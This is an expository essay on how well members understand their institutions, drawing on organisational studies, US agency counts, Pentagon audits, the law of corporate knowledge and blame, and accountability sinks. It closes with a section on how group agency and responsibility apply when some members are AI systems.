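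More detailed rules have a similar drawback. Scott points out that workers can almost halt production by following every rule to the letter, which is called a work-to-rule strike. This works because production depends on informal practices that nobody could write down in full. If the hospital banned everything outside its written procedures, members could more easily read about how it worked, but it would work less well. In *The Legibility Tradeoff*, Agaram (2014) criticises mandatory sentencing laws in the United States for the same reason, since they replace people's discretion with rules that cannot account for unusual cases.

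Scott criticizes standard records, but he says the same simplifications that help a state tax and conscript people also let it protect public health and help the poor. Records are probably most useful to members when they cover matters that are already fairly uniform, such as who approved a decision and when.

### Predictable but opaque

A nurse who knows only that the hospital wants shorter waits for emergency patients could have guessed that it would try to empty beds earlier. Agaram describes delegation as giving up some knowledge of the means in return for more control over the ends. Suppose the committee had told the wards to free their beds sooner and let each choose its own method. Everyone would know the hospital's goal, but hardly anyone would know all the methods the wards were using.

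Agency can therefore make an institution easier to understand in one respect and harder in another. The benefits office that applies a fixed formula fails the causal test for agency, yet any clerk can work out exactly what it will pay. An institution that pursues its goal by any available means does better on the tests, but its flexibility makes its methods harder to predict.

Flexibility also affects what members can change. If the nurses got the eleven o'clock rule repealed but the ministry still judged the hospital by its waiting times, the committee would probably find another way to empty the beds, such as moving patients to a lounge. In that case, knowing how to change the rule would not have told the nurses how to change the result. Knowing the goal would still help them choose their arguments, because evidence that the rule made emergency patients wait longer would probably persuade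 the committee sooner than complaints about comfort.

An institution's reasons are especially hard to find when no member holds them. In the earlier example, a manufacturer's rules committed it to recalling a part although nobody there thought it should. An employee who asked the engineers and lawyers about the recall would get sincere answers, but nobody's opinion would explain it, so the written procedure is a better guide to the company's reasons than its staff are. To understand the recall, she would have to combine the engineers' finding about safety with the lawyers' finding about the company's duty, and know that the rules gave each group the final say on its own question.

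An institution's decision may also have no reason behind it. In the garbage-can simulations, groups made many decisions that solved no problem. A lecturer who cannot see why her university changed its curriculum may assume that someone more senior knows, when nobody does. She can look for a goal that would explain the change and check whether it also predicts the university's next few decisions. If no goal she can think of predicts them better than guesswork, the new curriculum may reflect who had time to attend the meetings.

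## What studies show members know about their institution

Researchers have asked managers to trace how their company's work gets done, name its priorities, rate how well it is run, and say who goes to whom for advice. The managers did badly on most of these tasks, but worse on some than on others.

### Managers who mapped their own companies

*Moving off the Map* (Huising, 2019) studied six teams of employees at five companies, each team assigned to redesign how its company operated. Four of the companies were in the Fortune 500, and the fifth was a regional insurer. Of the 52 team members, 48 took part. They had worked for their companies for about 14 years on average, and more than half were managers or directors. Team leaders had picked them as top performers who knew the work and would question what people told them.

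Each team first had to find out how the company currently made a product, processed a claim or kept a client. Its members followed the work from beginning to end, watching colleagues and asking them about it. They drew a map showing every activity, who did it, how long it took, which tools and information it needed, who received the work next, and what happened when someone found an error. Huising interviewed the team members, observed them, and read their plans and maps.

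Most of them had never seen the pieces in one place and had assumed there was a design. One manager said she had been "assuming that somebody did this [the process] on purpose". The maps instead showed years of local fixes, which departments had chosen to suit themselves and which eventually interfered with each other. There may once have been an overall plan, but growth, new leaders and reorganisations had obscured it. People looked after their own part and wrongly assumed that others were managing the connections between the parts.

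These managers had taken what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards their company's procedures, and it had misled them into inferring that the company had a purpose in adopting them. The companies may still have been agents, since a firm can pursue profit fairly steadily through procedures that nobody designed. But a procedure's existence is weak evidence that the firm, or anyone in it, ever chose it.

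Senior management expected the team members to return to their old careers when the projects ended. In an article for managers, *Can you know too much about your organization?* (2019), Huising reports that 25 did, seven of them with a promotion. The other 23 took jobs in organisational change, 13 in permanent posts and ten in temporary or contract work that was often less secure than the jobs they had left.

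Huising attributes these moves to the team members' discovery that their colleagues had made up the procedures as they went along. This made them feel able to change the procedures, but also alienated from their old jobs. One had spent ten years improving a single part of the business, and now traced many of the problems on the map to that work. These people had good positions near the centre, came to want change, and then chose to move to the edge to pursue it. Earlier research had suggested instead that people at the edge push for change because they have less to lose.

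The study is inductive, meaning that Huising built her explanation from what she saw and heard instead of testing a prior hypothesis. Such studies can show that something happens and how the people involved make sense of it. This one shows that capable managers can spend many years in a company without knowing how its work fits together, so experience does not guarantee that knowledge.

The study cannot show how common this is. The five companies had already decided that their operations needed radical change, so they were probably messier than most, and teams assigned to find waste tend to find some. The reasons for the career moves are also uncertain. Some people may have left out of frustration, since only half of the projects moved towards wider use, and others because they had acquired a skill that employers wanted. Managers did not join the teams at random, so the study cannot separate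 these influences from the effect of seeing the map.

### What managers know about priorities and performance

Surveys cover many more companies, though in much less depth. *Why Strategy Execution Unravels* (Sull, Homkes and Sull, 2015) draws on answers from nearly 8,000 managers in more than 250 companies. Only 55 per cent of the middle managers could name even one of their company's top five priorities.

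Companies can easily miss that their members don't know the company's priorities, because people who cannot name the priorities will still say they understand them. *No One Knows Your Strategy* (Sull, Sull and Yoder, 2018) describes a large technology company where 97 per cent of respondents to an internal survey said they clearly understood its priorities. When the researchers asked managers to list the five priorities, only a quarter could name three. A third of the leaders responsible for carrying out the strategy could not name any.

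The test is harsh in one way, because reciting a list is different from understanding a company. Danley's objection to French, that official structures do not show how companies actually make decisions, applies to official priorities too. A manager who forgets that "customer focus" is on the list, but knows that the sales department earns its bonuses on volume, may predict the company's behavior better than a colleague who remembers all five priorities. The surveys therefore measure how well leaders have communicated their stated goals more than whether managers know which goals the company actually pursues.

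The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen compared managers' opinions of their firms with an outside measure. Their interviewers telephoned manufacturing firms and asked a manager at each, usually one who ran a plant, open questions about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracked its output and what happened to people who performed badly. The interviewers scored each answer from 1 to 5 without telling the manager, and they knew nothing about the firm's finances. Firms with higher scores tended to be more productive and profitable.

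*Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?* (Sadun, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2017) reviewed results from interviews with managers at about 12,000 firms in 34 countries. At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked the manager to rate how well managed the firm was from 1 to 10, excluding their own performance. Most managers thought their firms were better run than average, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with the firms' measured management scores.

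Much of this ignorance may be about other firms. A plant manager can describe her own plant accurately, as she must have done for the interviewers to score it, without knowing whether it is good by industry standards. That is still a large gap for someone deciding what to reform, because a manager who thinks a poor system is a good one has no reason to change it.

### Who goes to whom for advice

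The sociologist David Krackhardt studied how well employees of a small firm that sold and installed information systems understood the informal relationships among their colleagues. His paper, *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), is the usual starting point for claims that understanding these relationships brings power.

Krackhardt asked the firm's 36 employees whom they would go to for help or advice at work, and whom each of their colleagues would go to. One person may ask another without the reverse being true, so a complete answer covered 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible relationships. He asked about friendships in the same way. He counted a relationship as real if both people involved agreed that it existed, whatever anyone else believed. He then measured each employee's accuracy by how closely their picture of the whole firm matched these agreed relationships.

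Employees also rated how powerful their colleagues were. Those who saw the advice network more accurately were rated as more powerful, even after Krackhardt accounted for their formal rank and how central they were in the networks. Accuracy about friendships showed no such link.

Krackhardt thought of accurate knowledge as a source of power. For example, someone who knows whom the finance director consults can take a proposal to that person first. But power may also lead to knowledge, because colleagues have good reasons to keep a powerful person informed. A single survey of one firm is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The survey also measured reputation for influence, and a person who seems to know everyone's business may get credit for more influence than she has.

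*Effects of Network Accuracy on Individuals' Perceived Power* (Kilduff and Krackhardt, 2010) starts from the finding that people's perceptions of networks are systematically biased, although some people see them much more clearly than others. *Perceiving the political landscape*, which examines a network of legislators, agency heads, lobbyists and staff, reports that recent studies have found that people tend to overestimate how central they are. Most of those studies covered groups of fewer than 30.

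People also perceive some kinds of relationships more accurately than others. Labianca (2013) measured how accurately each person in a group of 39 perceived the relationships among the others. Average accuracy was highest for who trusted whom with work and lowest for who disliked whom. This would make sense if people show trust openly by handing over tasks but hide their dislikes. Hidden dislikes could make it harder to get a rule repealed, because they may decide which allies will work together.

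All these groups were small enough for everyone to know everyone else by name. In a hospital with 10,000 staff, the same questionnaire would cover almost 100 million possible relationships. No one could know a network that size accurately, so if accurate knowledge of the network gives someone power there, it must be knowledge of a small part of it.

Huising's results also count against a simple link between knowledge and power. Her team members came to understand their companies far better than their colleagues did, yet half of their projects stalled. They had learned how the work flowed, which is different from learning who could block a change to it. If Krackhardt's employees gained from what they knew, it was from knowing who could block a change.

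### Whether senior people know more

Senior members do seem to understand their institution's stated goals better than junior ones. In the 2015 survey by Sull and colleagues, just over half of top executives said they had a clear sense of how their company's main priorities fitted together, compared with fewer than a third of their direct reports and 16 per cent of front-line supervisors. These differences are unsurprising because top executives usually write the priorities, but it is more surprising that nearly half of those executives did not report a clear sense of how the priorities fitted together.

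Rank helps much less with knowledge of operations. When one of Huising's teams took its chief executive through the finished map, he told them that things were even worse than he had imagined. This is only one remark, but it fits the rest of her evidence. Experienced managers and directors made up most of the teams, and they were as surprised as anyone. The plant managers in Bloom and Van Reenen's interviews were also senior, and their overall ratings of their firms were nearly worthless.

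No study has given people at every level of one large institution the same test on its goals, procedures and relationships, so any general conclusion has to combine studies that measured different things. Most likely, senior people know more about what the institution is supposed to be doing, junior people know more about what happens in their own part of it, and neither group knows much about how the parts connect.

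### How many agencies the US government has

Citizens have a harder task than employees, because most of them see their government only from outside. Even counting the agencies of the United States government is difficult. In 2012 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how the government operates, published the *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* by the political scientists David Lewis and Jennifer Selin. They wrote that "there is no authoritative list of government agencies" (quoted in Kamensky 2013, *Mapping the Contours of the Federal Government*). Official sources at the time gave very different numbers.

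| Source in 2012 | Independent agencies | Units within departments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA.gov | 78 | 174 | 252 |
| United States Government Manual | 96 | 220 | 316 |
| USA.gov | 137 | 268 | 405 |

The range later widened. In *How Many Federal Agencies Exist?*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, collected official tallies that ran from 61, in a list of agencies planning new rules, to 443, on USA.gov. The institute treats the spread as a sign that nobody knows what the government contains.

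Most of the spread comes from differences in how people define an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* explains that Congress has never given a single definition and instead defines the word separately for each law. The Federal Agricultural Mortgage Corporation, for example, serves a public purpose, but private shareholders choose two thirds of its board. Two officials could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is an agency. Lewis and Selin counted only bodies led by someone whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, which leaves out hundreds of advisory commissions, according to ACUS (2018).

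A disagreement about definitions can make a government harder to understand. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to respond to requests for their records. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that the Office of Administration, which serves the White House, was not an agency under that act. Someone who wanted its records could have known exactly what the office did and still needed a court to decide whether it had to respond.

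Out-of-date lists can also easily mislead the public, even when the officials responsible for them are not mistaken. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Open the Books, a spending watchdog, had checked the 441 agencies on the Federal Register's website and found that 75 no longer existed. One of them, the Air Quality National Commission, had closed in 1981. The office in charge of the site replied that it lists every agency that has published in the Federal Register since at least the late 1990s, and that nobody meant it as a list of current agencies.

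Employment figures show more clearly the difference between using different definitions and not knowing. In 2012 the government had either 2.13 million or 2.85 million civilian employees, depending mainly on whether the count included the Postal Service's 646,000. Adding or subtracting known groups reconciles the two figures. But the government did not systematically count the people who worked for it under contract, so no choice of definition could supply that number. The best figure available was an outside estimate of 7.6 million. If that was even roughly right, contract workers outnumbered civilian employees by more than two to one.

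### What the Pentagon can show that it owns

The US Department of Defense is the largest case of such ignorance. It has failed every annual audit since 2018, most recently its ninth, on 16 November 2026. It reported $4.9 trillion in assets and $5.2 trillion in liabilities, but the auditors could not get enough evidence to say whether its financial statements were reliable. As International Business Times UK points out in *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*, this is not a finding that anyone stole money or falsified the accounts.

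The Pentagon's 2025 audit found 26 material weaknesses, meaning faults serious enough that the accounts could contain large errors. One concerned the shared pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter. The problem was a lack of reliable data, not a dispute over what counts as a spare part. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the department could not produce reliable data to verify the parts' "existence, completeness or value".

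Presumably someone knows where each part is, perhaps the mechanic who put it on a shelf or the contractor who stores it, but the department has no way to bring that knowledge together so that anyone can check it. It runs 149 financial management systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), and some of the technology uses code that is 50 years old.

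Parts of the department do much better, although reports differ on how many. In a Reuters interview carried by The Straits Times, the department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had passed, up from 11, and that they held 56 per cent of its assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which summarises the trade publication Breaking Defense, says that 12 units had passed and that the department expects four more to pass by February 2027, which would bring their share of its assets to 56 per cent. The department's press release, quoted in Truthdig's *Pentagon Fails 9th Straight Audit, Can’t Account for $2 Trillion*, says that clean opinions "will cover" that share. The 56 per cent therefore looks like a forecast that Reuters reported as a result.

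Truthdig's headline makes the opposite error. If units with 56 per cent of the assets pass, the other units will still hold about $2.2 trillion. But a unit can fail because of a few bad records, so that figure is a loose upper limit on the value of the assets those units cannot document. A base commander may know that her runway exists even though the department has no acceptable record of its value.

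The audit tests whether the Pentagon can prove to an independent outsider what it owns and owes, so it also provides little evidence about whether the Pentagon knows other things, such as which of its units are ready to fight. The failures still affect what its leaders can do, since someone deciding whether to buy more F-35 parts needs to know how many there already are.

Officials need authority to enforce financial policies as well as better records. In a report published on 30 November 2026, GAO found that the department's comptroller sets its financial policies but that no document gives the comptroller power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow them. The heads of the three services report directly to the defence secretary. An official could therefore know which service was keeping bad records and have a policy that would fix them, but be unable to make that service apply it.

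## How members govern an institution they only partly understand

Suppose Congress let the Pentagon's comptroller cut the budget of any armed service that kept bad records. If the Navy is an agent that protects its budget, the threat gives it a reason to improve its records, and the comptroller does not need to know which office is at fault. If the Navy is only a collection of offices with their own routines, a cut may not change how they keep records. The comptroller would then have to discipline particular people or rewrite particular procedures, which would require knowing the Navy much better.

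The causal test for agency is a rough guide to which remedy will work. An institution that adapts when the effects of its actions change will probably respond to incentives. The benefits office with a fixed formula would pay a fine and keep using the formula, so a reformer would have to get the formula changed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether an organisation is a moral agent. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he points out that a court can fine the organisation either way, and he thinks the fine would deter and compensate just as well. He is right about compensation. A fine deters only if something in the organisation responds to it, but that could be a few worried directors, so individualists can also explain why fines work.

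To blame a company, we have to assume more about it than we do to fine it. Pettit notes in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that we don't blame hurricanes, and that we train dogs with rewards and penalties. We blame people because they can recognise a standard, see that they fell short of it and do better. Pettit thinks companies can do this too, because their authorised spokespeople make commitments that the other members have to live up to. If a company's officers agree to repay a loan, unhappy shareholders cannot later say that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended.

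### The problem of many hands

Members often find it hard to identify one person to blame for what their institution did. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem, responsibility voids, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, and fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility is fragmented when, for example, one manager hurries the drilling of an oil well and another skips a safety test.

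Thompson thinks officials escape blame too easily. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Amina, the regional manager who signed the form closing the shop in Leeds, could say this, because her deputy would have signed it instead. But the deputy could have said the same about whoever came next, and if the excuse worked for all of them, nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore asks whether an act would have been necessary if nobody else had been ready to do it. Amina's signature would have been necessary, so she can share responsibility for the closure even though she could not have prevented it.

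He is similarly strict about ignorance and compulsion as excuses. An oil executive can be responsible for a crew's skipped check without having foreseen it, if he should have known such mistakes were likely, perhaps because he was rewarding crews for speed. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options. A regulator may have had to allow deep-water drilling but could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety.

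List discusses a criterion that does the same for votes. Suppose a committee of twelve needs seven votes to pass a motion and gets nine. No single one of the nine could have stopped it by switching sides. But each of them belongs to a group of seven whose votes were enough to pass it, and that group would have fallen short without her vote. Each of the nine therefore counts as a contributor.

These arguments restore much individual responsibility, but Thompson accepts that the harm from a great disaster can exceed everything for which individuals are to blame. The harm often comes from the organisation's structure, which many people shaped over many years, including some who have since left. He therefore suggests that investigators separate individual mistakes from structural faults, and that the organisation then name particular people to monitor and correct the structure. If they neglect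 this job and another disaster follows, it will be clear who is to blame.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals. The commission's report blamed a "failure of imagination" and stated that "information was not shared". A reader cannot tell from this who failed to share what, or which office needs redesigning.

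Thompson's overseers would need to be independent of the people they watch, but they would also need inside knowledge, and much of that comes from friendships with those people.

### Blaming the institution as well

List's three conditions for holding a group responsible are moral judgment, access to information and control. He considers access to information the easiest to meet, since a company can study the effects of its actions at least as well as a person can. Control requires that the company had a real alternative and that its own decision made the difference to what it did. If a board considered a safer plan and rejected it, the company probably had control. It would not have had control over an accident caused by a driver fainting.

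The condition about moral judgment is the hardest to check. Pettit argues that a company could not excuse itself by announcing that it cannot tell right from wrong, because it would need those concepts to make the announcement. That doesn't seem to follow, because a press officer who understands right and wrong could write the announcement for a company that has no way of acting on a moral objection. Townsend Thoresen may have been such a company. Its ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, sank because it sailed with its bow doors open. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had ridiculed the idea in memos.

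Critics of corporate blame worry that it lets guilty individuals escape. Pettit thinks that even if courts pursued individuals first, no one would be held responsible for some harms, because many individuals have reasonable excuses, such as not knowing the effects of what they did, following an established practice or fearing for their jobs. If a court accepted these excuses and could not blame the company either, people could set up companies to do profitable harm with little risk. Thompson objects only to blaming the organisation alone, because that treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. A court can avoid both problems by pursuing both the company and the individuals.

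The worry that corporate blame punishes the innocent is harder to answer. A ban on a ferry company's sailings, for example, would cost deckhands their wages. Employees can also lose wages when a company loses a lawsuit over a debt, and few people think courts should stop enforcing debts for that reason. But punishment is supposed to fall on the guilty, which is a reason to prefer sanctions that make a company change its procedures.

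Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, denies that companies are responsible in addition to their members. He argues that members control a group's attitudes through strategic behaviour and are therefore responsible for what it does. For example, the workers who gave up a pay rise to buy a safety guard that none of them thought worthwhile could each have prevented the purchase by voting against a premise they believed. But a worker would have had to know that the votes on the premises would settle the matter, and how her colleagues were likely to vote. In a company of three she might well know both. An official whose finding is one of hundreds that feed into a ministry's decision usually does not, so Moen's argument seems weaker for institutions that their members understand poorly.

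### What the Bank of New England knew

In the 1980s, American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 visits to the same branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single sum of cash. The bank did not report any of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies, but McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted.

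In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction for breaking a reporting rule. To convict, the jury had to find that the bank knew about the rule and broke it wilfully. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in the course of their work. If one employee knew one part of the rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict a company merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court reasoned that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had put the pieces together.

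The main criticism of this collective-knowledge doctrine is that it can treat carelessness as a crime. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) describes an employee who certifies to a government agency that her company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. Under the doctrine, the company knew its statement was false, even though neither employee lied. Several law-review articles quoted in NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* make the same criticism about negligence.

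Later courts have often agreed to combine what different members knew, but they have generally refused to treat innocent pieces of knowledge, combined, as criminal intent. Prosecutors have also become more cautious. In December 2025, senior officials at the US Justice Department said that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they could also charge an individual.

Nyquist and colleagues, whose law firm defends companies, argue that even the bank's conviction depended on one person. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". But the judge had also allowed the jury to convict the bank for flagrant indifference as an organisation, and the First Circuit thought the evidence could support that too. Employees had guessed that McDonough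 was a bookmaker and suspected that he was trying to avoid the reports.

Group-agent realists have good reason to reject the doctrine, even though it may seem to support their view. On the functional test, information counts as a company's belief only if it helps guide what the company does. The manufacturer that had to recall a part met this test, because its rules combined its engineers' and lawyers' findings into a decision. Nothing combined what the two employees knew about the conflict of interest, so their company had drawn no conclusion from the two facts. The bank is an easier case because its branch manual told staff to treat several transactions by one customer as a single transaction if they totaled $10,000 or more, and a memo had told every head teller much the same. A court therefore didn't need to combine different employees' knowledge to say that the bank knew the rule.

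In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Connor Elliott, a law student, proposes a different test, which asks whether the company had built a system capable of taking in the information it needed to obey the law. Elliott misstates the bank case by saying that McDonough used several tellers on each visit, but his proposal does not depend on this detail. The test would spare a company whose employee ignored a sound procedure that the company normally enforced. It might also catch companies whose managers keep departments apart so that nobody learns too much. Sarch (2024), in *Collective Knowledge and the Limits of the Expanded Identification Doctrine*, argues that British law still does not deal well with such managers, despite a 2023 reform.

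### What each remedy requires members to know

Few members will ever take their institution to court. The table lists more ordinary ways to influence it and what a member has to understand to use each one well.

| Means | What the member needs to know | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Which question the vote settles and how the votes combine | How staff will carry out the decision |
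| Changing the decision rule | How the new rule would treat future questions | Other members' views on today's question |
| Exit | Whether she would be better off elsewhere | Why the institution is doing badly |
| Voice | What is wrong and who could change it | How most of the institution works |
| Audit | What the auditors checked and whether they are independent | The records themselves |
| Protected disclosure | A fact that suggests wrongdoing | Who else is involved, and why |

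The terms "exit" and "voice" come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it from within, for example by complaining. A bakery's customers can leave without knowing why the bread got worse, but the baker cannot learn what to fix from the fall in sales. The baker can learn this from a complaint, provided it reaches someone able to act on it.

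Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman wondered why the Nigerian railways remained so bad when they had to compete with lorries. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to the roads. The railways could afford to lose them because public money covered the losses. The same problem applies to any institution that does not depend on the people who leave it, such as a ministry that can keep its whole budget after losing the officials most willing to criticize it.

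An audit lets members rely on someone else's understanding, but somebody still has to act on it. One of the Bank of New England's auditors had discussed with both head tellers the duty to report a customer's multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, but the bank still did not report McDonough's withdrawals.

Wong's position shows why voice can fail even when a member knows exactly what is wrong. She knew that the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her, but Murphy was also the obvious person to complain to. Rules on protected disclosure give an employee like her another route, sometimes to a body outside the institution, and forbid her employer to punish her for using it. In Britain, she must reasonably believe that disclosure is in the public interest and that her information tends to show something such as a crime or a danger to safety. She does not have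 to prove it or understand the rest of the institution, although whoever receives her report will have to understand more.

Protection from punishment can also help people admit their own mistakes. *Accountability sinks*, an essay on the blog 250bpm, describes a collision at Los Angeles airport in 1991. An air traffic controller, Robin Wascher, cleared a jet to land on a runway where she had told a small plane to wait, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor which plane she thought the jet had hit and later testified in detail. Nobody punished her. The investigation drew attention to faulty radar and distracting extra duties, which would have endangered planes no matter who was in the tower. Sparing her punishment is compatible with Thompson's complaint about the September 11 commission, because he wants investigators to establish who did what even when nobody deserves punishment.

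### Requisite variety

All these means can bring in more information than the people in charge can use. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control that he called the law of requisite variety. He defined variety as the number of different states something can be in. Under this law, a controller needs enough variety in its responses to match the variety of the problems it faces.

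Suppose twelve kinds of problem can delay a hospital patient's discharge, and the committee in charge of beds has three possible responses. Suppose also that the same response to two different problems always gives two different results. If three responses have to cover twelve problems, at least one of them has to cover four or more, so there will be at least four different results. In general, with *D* kinds of problem and *R* responses, the number of different results is at least

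*D* / *R*.

If the committee wants a single result, with every patient out by eleven, it needs twelve responses.

The assumption about results is a strong one. One response can deal with several problems: a hospital lounge frees beds whether patients are waiting for medicines or for a daughter to finish work. A thermostat needs only two responses because the differences it ignores hardly matter. The law is therefore most useful as a warning to check which differences a procedure ignores. Nobody can count all the states of a hospital, and even enthusiasts accept that human organisations have no unit comparable to megabytes per second.

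Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied these ideas to organisations, which he divided into five functions. The first, operations, does the work, and the second, regulation, handles routine problems. The third manages the present as well as possible. The fourth, intelligence, watches the outside world and plans for change. The fifth, which Beer called identity, balances the needs of the present against those of the future.

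Each level of an institution treats the one below it as a black box, monitoring its inputs and outputs. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), the economist and former bank regulator Dan Davies explains that this depends on a bargain in which a department may organise itself however it likes as long as it does its job and stays within the agreed resources. A hospital board, for example, can then concentrate on results and exceptions and leave the details of each ward to its staff.

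Elliott tests Beer's model on the Bank of New England, treating the tellers as operations and the reporting rules as regulation. He thinks the rules were too simple to catch a customer who split up his withdrawals. But the bank's manual told staff what to do about such customers, and at least one head teller understood this, yet the bank did not follow it. More variety, meaning a wider range of possible responses, would not have helped much, because the bank lacked someone willing to enforce its rules.

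The law fits another case in *Accountability sinks* better. A credit company's cards had room for only 24 characters of the customer's name, and its system had no way to deal with longer names. Employees pointed out that some applicants had such names, but the business team decided that these applicants were too few to justify a new design. The company rejected their applications without telling them why.

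### Accountability sinks

A rejected applicant who phoned the credit company would probably reach a clerk who had not made the decision and could not change it. Davies calls this an accountability sink, a mechanism that produces decisions no identifiable person owns. His book, *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of an airline passenger who loses her seat to someone with more frequent-flyer points. The gate attendant cannot help, and company policy prevents the passenger from speaking to anyone who can.

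His most extreme example is from Schiphol Airport, near Amsterdam, where 440 ground squirrels arrived on a KLM flight from Beijing in April 1999 without the right import papers. They could not continue to their buyer in Athens, and nobody could correct the mistake or send them back. Following an order from the Dutch agriculture ministry, airport staff put them all into an industrial shredder designed for newborn chicks. KLM later said that the order was unethical and that its employees had acted "formally correctly" but made an "assessment mistake". Davies replies that nobody can expect workers to follow orders 99 times and then use their own judgment on the hundredth.

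Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability", quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This explains why shouting at the gate attendant is unfair, but the law is too strong if being accountable includes giving an explanation. An attendant who cannot return a passenger's seat could still tell her which department wrote the rule and how to complain to it. The passenger already understands what the airline did and why, but she doesn't know how to change it.

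Davies came to accept, while writing the book, that some accountability sinks are useful. People want a judge to apply the written law even when she would prefer a different result. But courts usually allow appeals, and a legislature can change the law. Davies thinks the real damage comes from breaking the link that lets people at the bottom of a system tell decision-makers what is happening to them. So, roughly, he considers a sink harmful if news of a bad result can't reach anyone who can change the rule.

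At Schiphol, a duty officer with authority to suspend the order might have been enough. Such powers have drawbacks, because people will ask for exceptions they do not deserve and some officers will favour their friends. But the officer would not have needed to understand the whole system of import controls. As far as Davies could reconstruct, the ministry had expected to destroy animals only rarely and had seen the rule mainly as a threat to make people careful with their paperwork. An officer who knew that, and who heard that there were 440 squirrels in the shed, would have known enough to suspend the order.

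## What changes when some members are AI systems

An AI system could have done the duty officer's job at Schiphol. It could have read the ministry's order, the import rules and the airline's messages within seconds, then either suspended the order or passed it to the staff who operated the shredder. If institutions give AI systems many jobs like this one, the tests for agency and the conditions for blame will have to apply to groups whose members are not all human.

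### Institutions as a kind of artificial intelligence

Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argued that people already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations. He used a standard AI textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. List similarly treats group agents as a special case of AI whose hardware is social instead of electronic. A firm's files, votes and reporting lines do roughly what memory and programs do in a computer.

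List thinks firms and AI systems also raise the same problem about blame, because both can do harm for which no human is fully responsible. He compares the designers of an AI system to the parents of an adult. They helped make it what it is, but they are not automatically responsible for everything it does. A person's share of responsibility depends on whether they operated, authorised or designed the system, just as a manager's share depends on her role in the firm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued that the makers of a learning machine cannot be responsible for behaviour they could not predict, but List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses them.

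A firm's judgments supervene on its members and their relations, but an AI system's judgments do not supervene on the people who built it, who only cause it to be the way it is. Individualists hold that whatever an institution does consists of things that people do, but this is no longer obviously true when an AI system in a benefits office decides a claim. An individualist could say that the system is a tool, so the decision belongs to whoever chose to use it. That seems right for a fixed formula, but less so for a system that weighs evidence no official has seen and reaches a conclusion no official expected. The alternative is to count the system as another individual that acts, which Velasquez could not accept unless the system had a conscious mind.

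### Whether a mixed group is still an agent

The functional test does not depend on what the members are made of. Suppose the manufacturer that had to recall a part replaces its engineers with AI systems that inspect parts. If the company passed the test before, it still passes, because its rules still combine the AI systems' finding with the lawyers' finding, and the result still guides what the company does.

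In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a more exact test with AI systems in mind. They count a group as a collective agent if a simpler causal model, with one decision-maker rationally pursuing one goal, correctly predicts what the group does and preserves the causal relationships in a more detailed model of the group. Kenton and colleagues had thought that an actor and a critic could count as a single agent, but did not explain what justified the simpler model. Jørgensen and colleagues also address a version of the problem raised by Dennett's lectern. Anything can be said to pursue a goal that gives every outcome the same value, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances.

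Replacing people with AI systems could still weaken the case for group agency, because the realist argument starts from members who disagree. Three copies of one AI model serving as judges, given the same file and instructions, will usually reach the same verdict on every question. Their majority view is then as consistent as each copy's own, and the court, like the firm whose founder decides everything, has no judgment that its members lack. Averaging the estimates of a hundred copies would also remove little error, because copies tend to share their mistakes.

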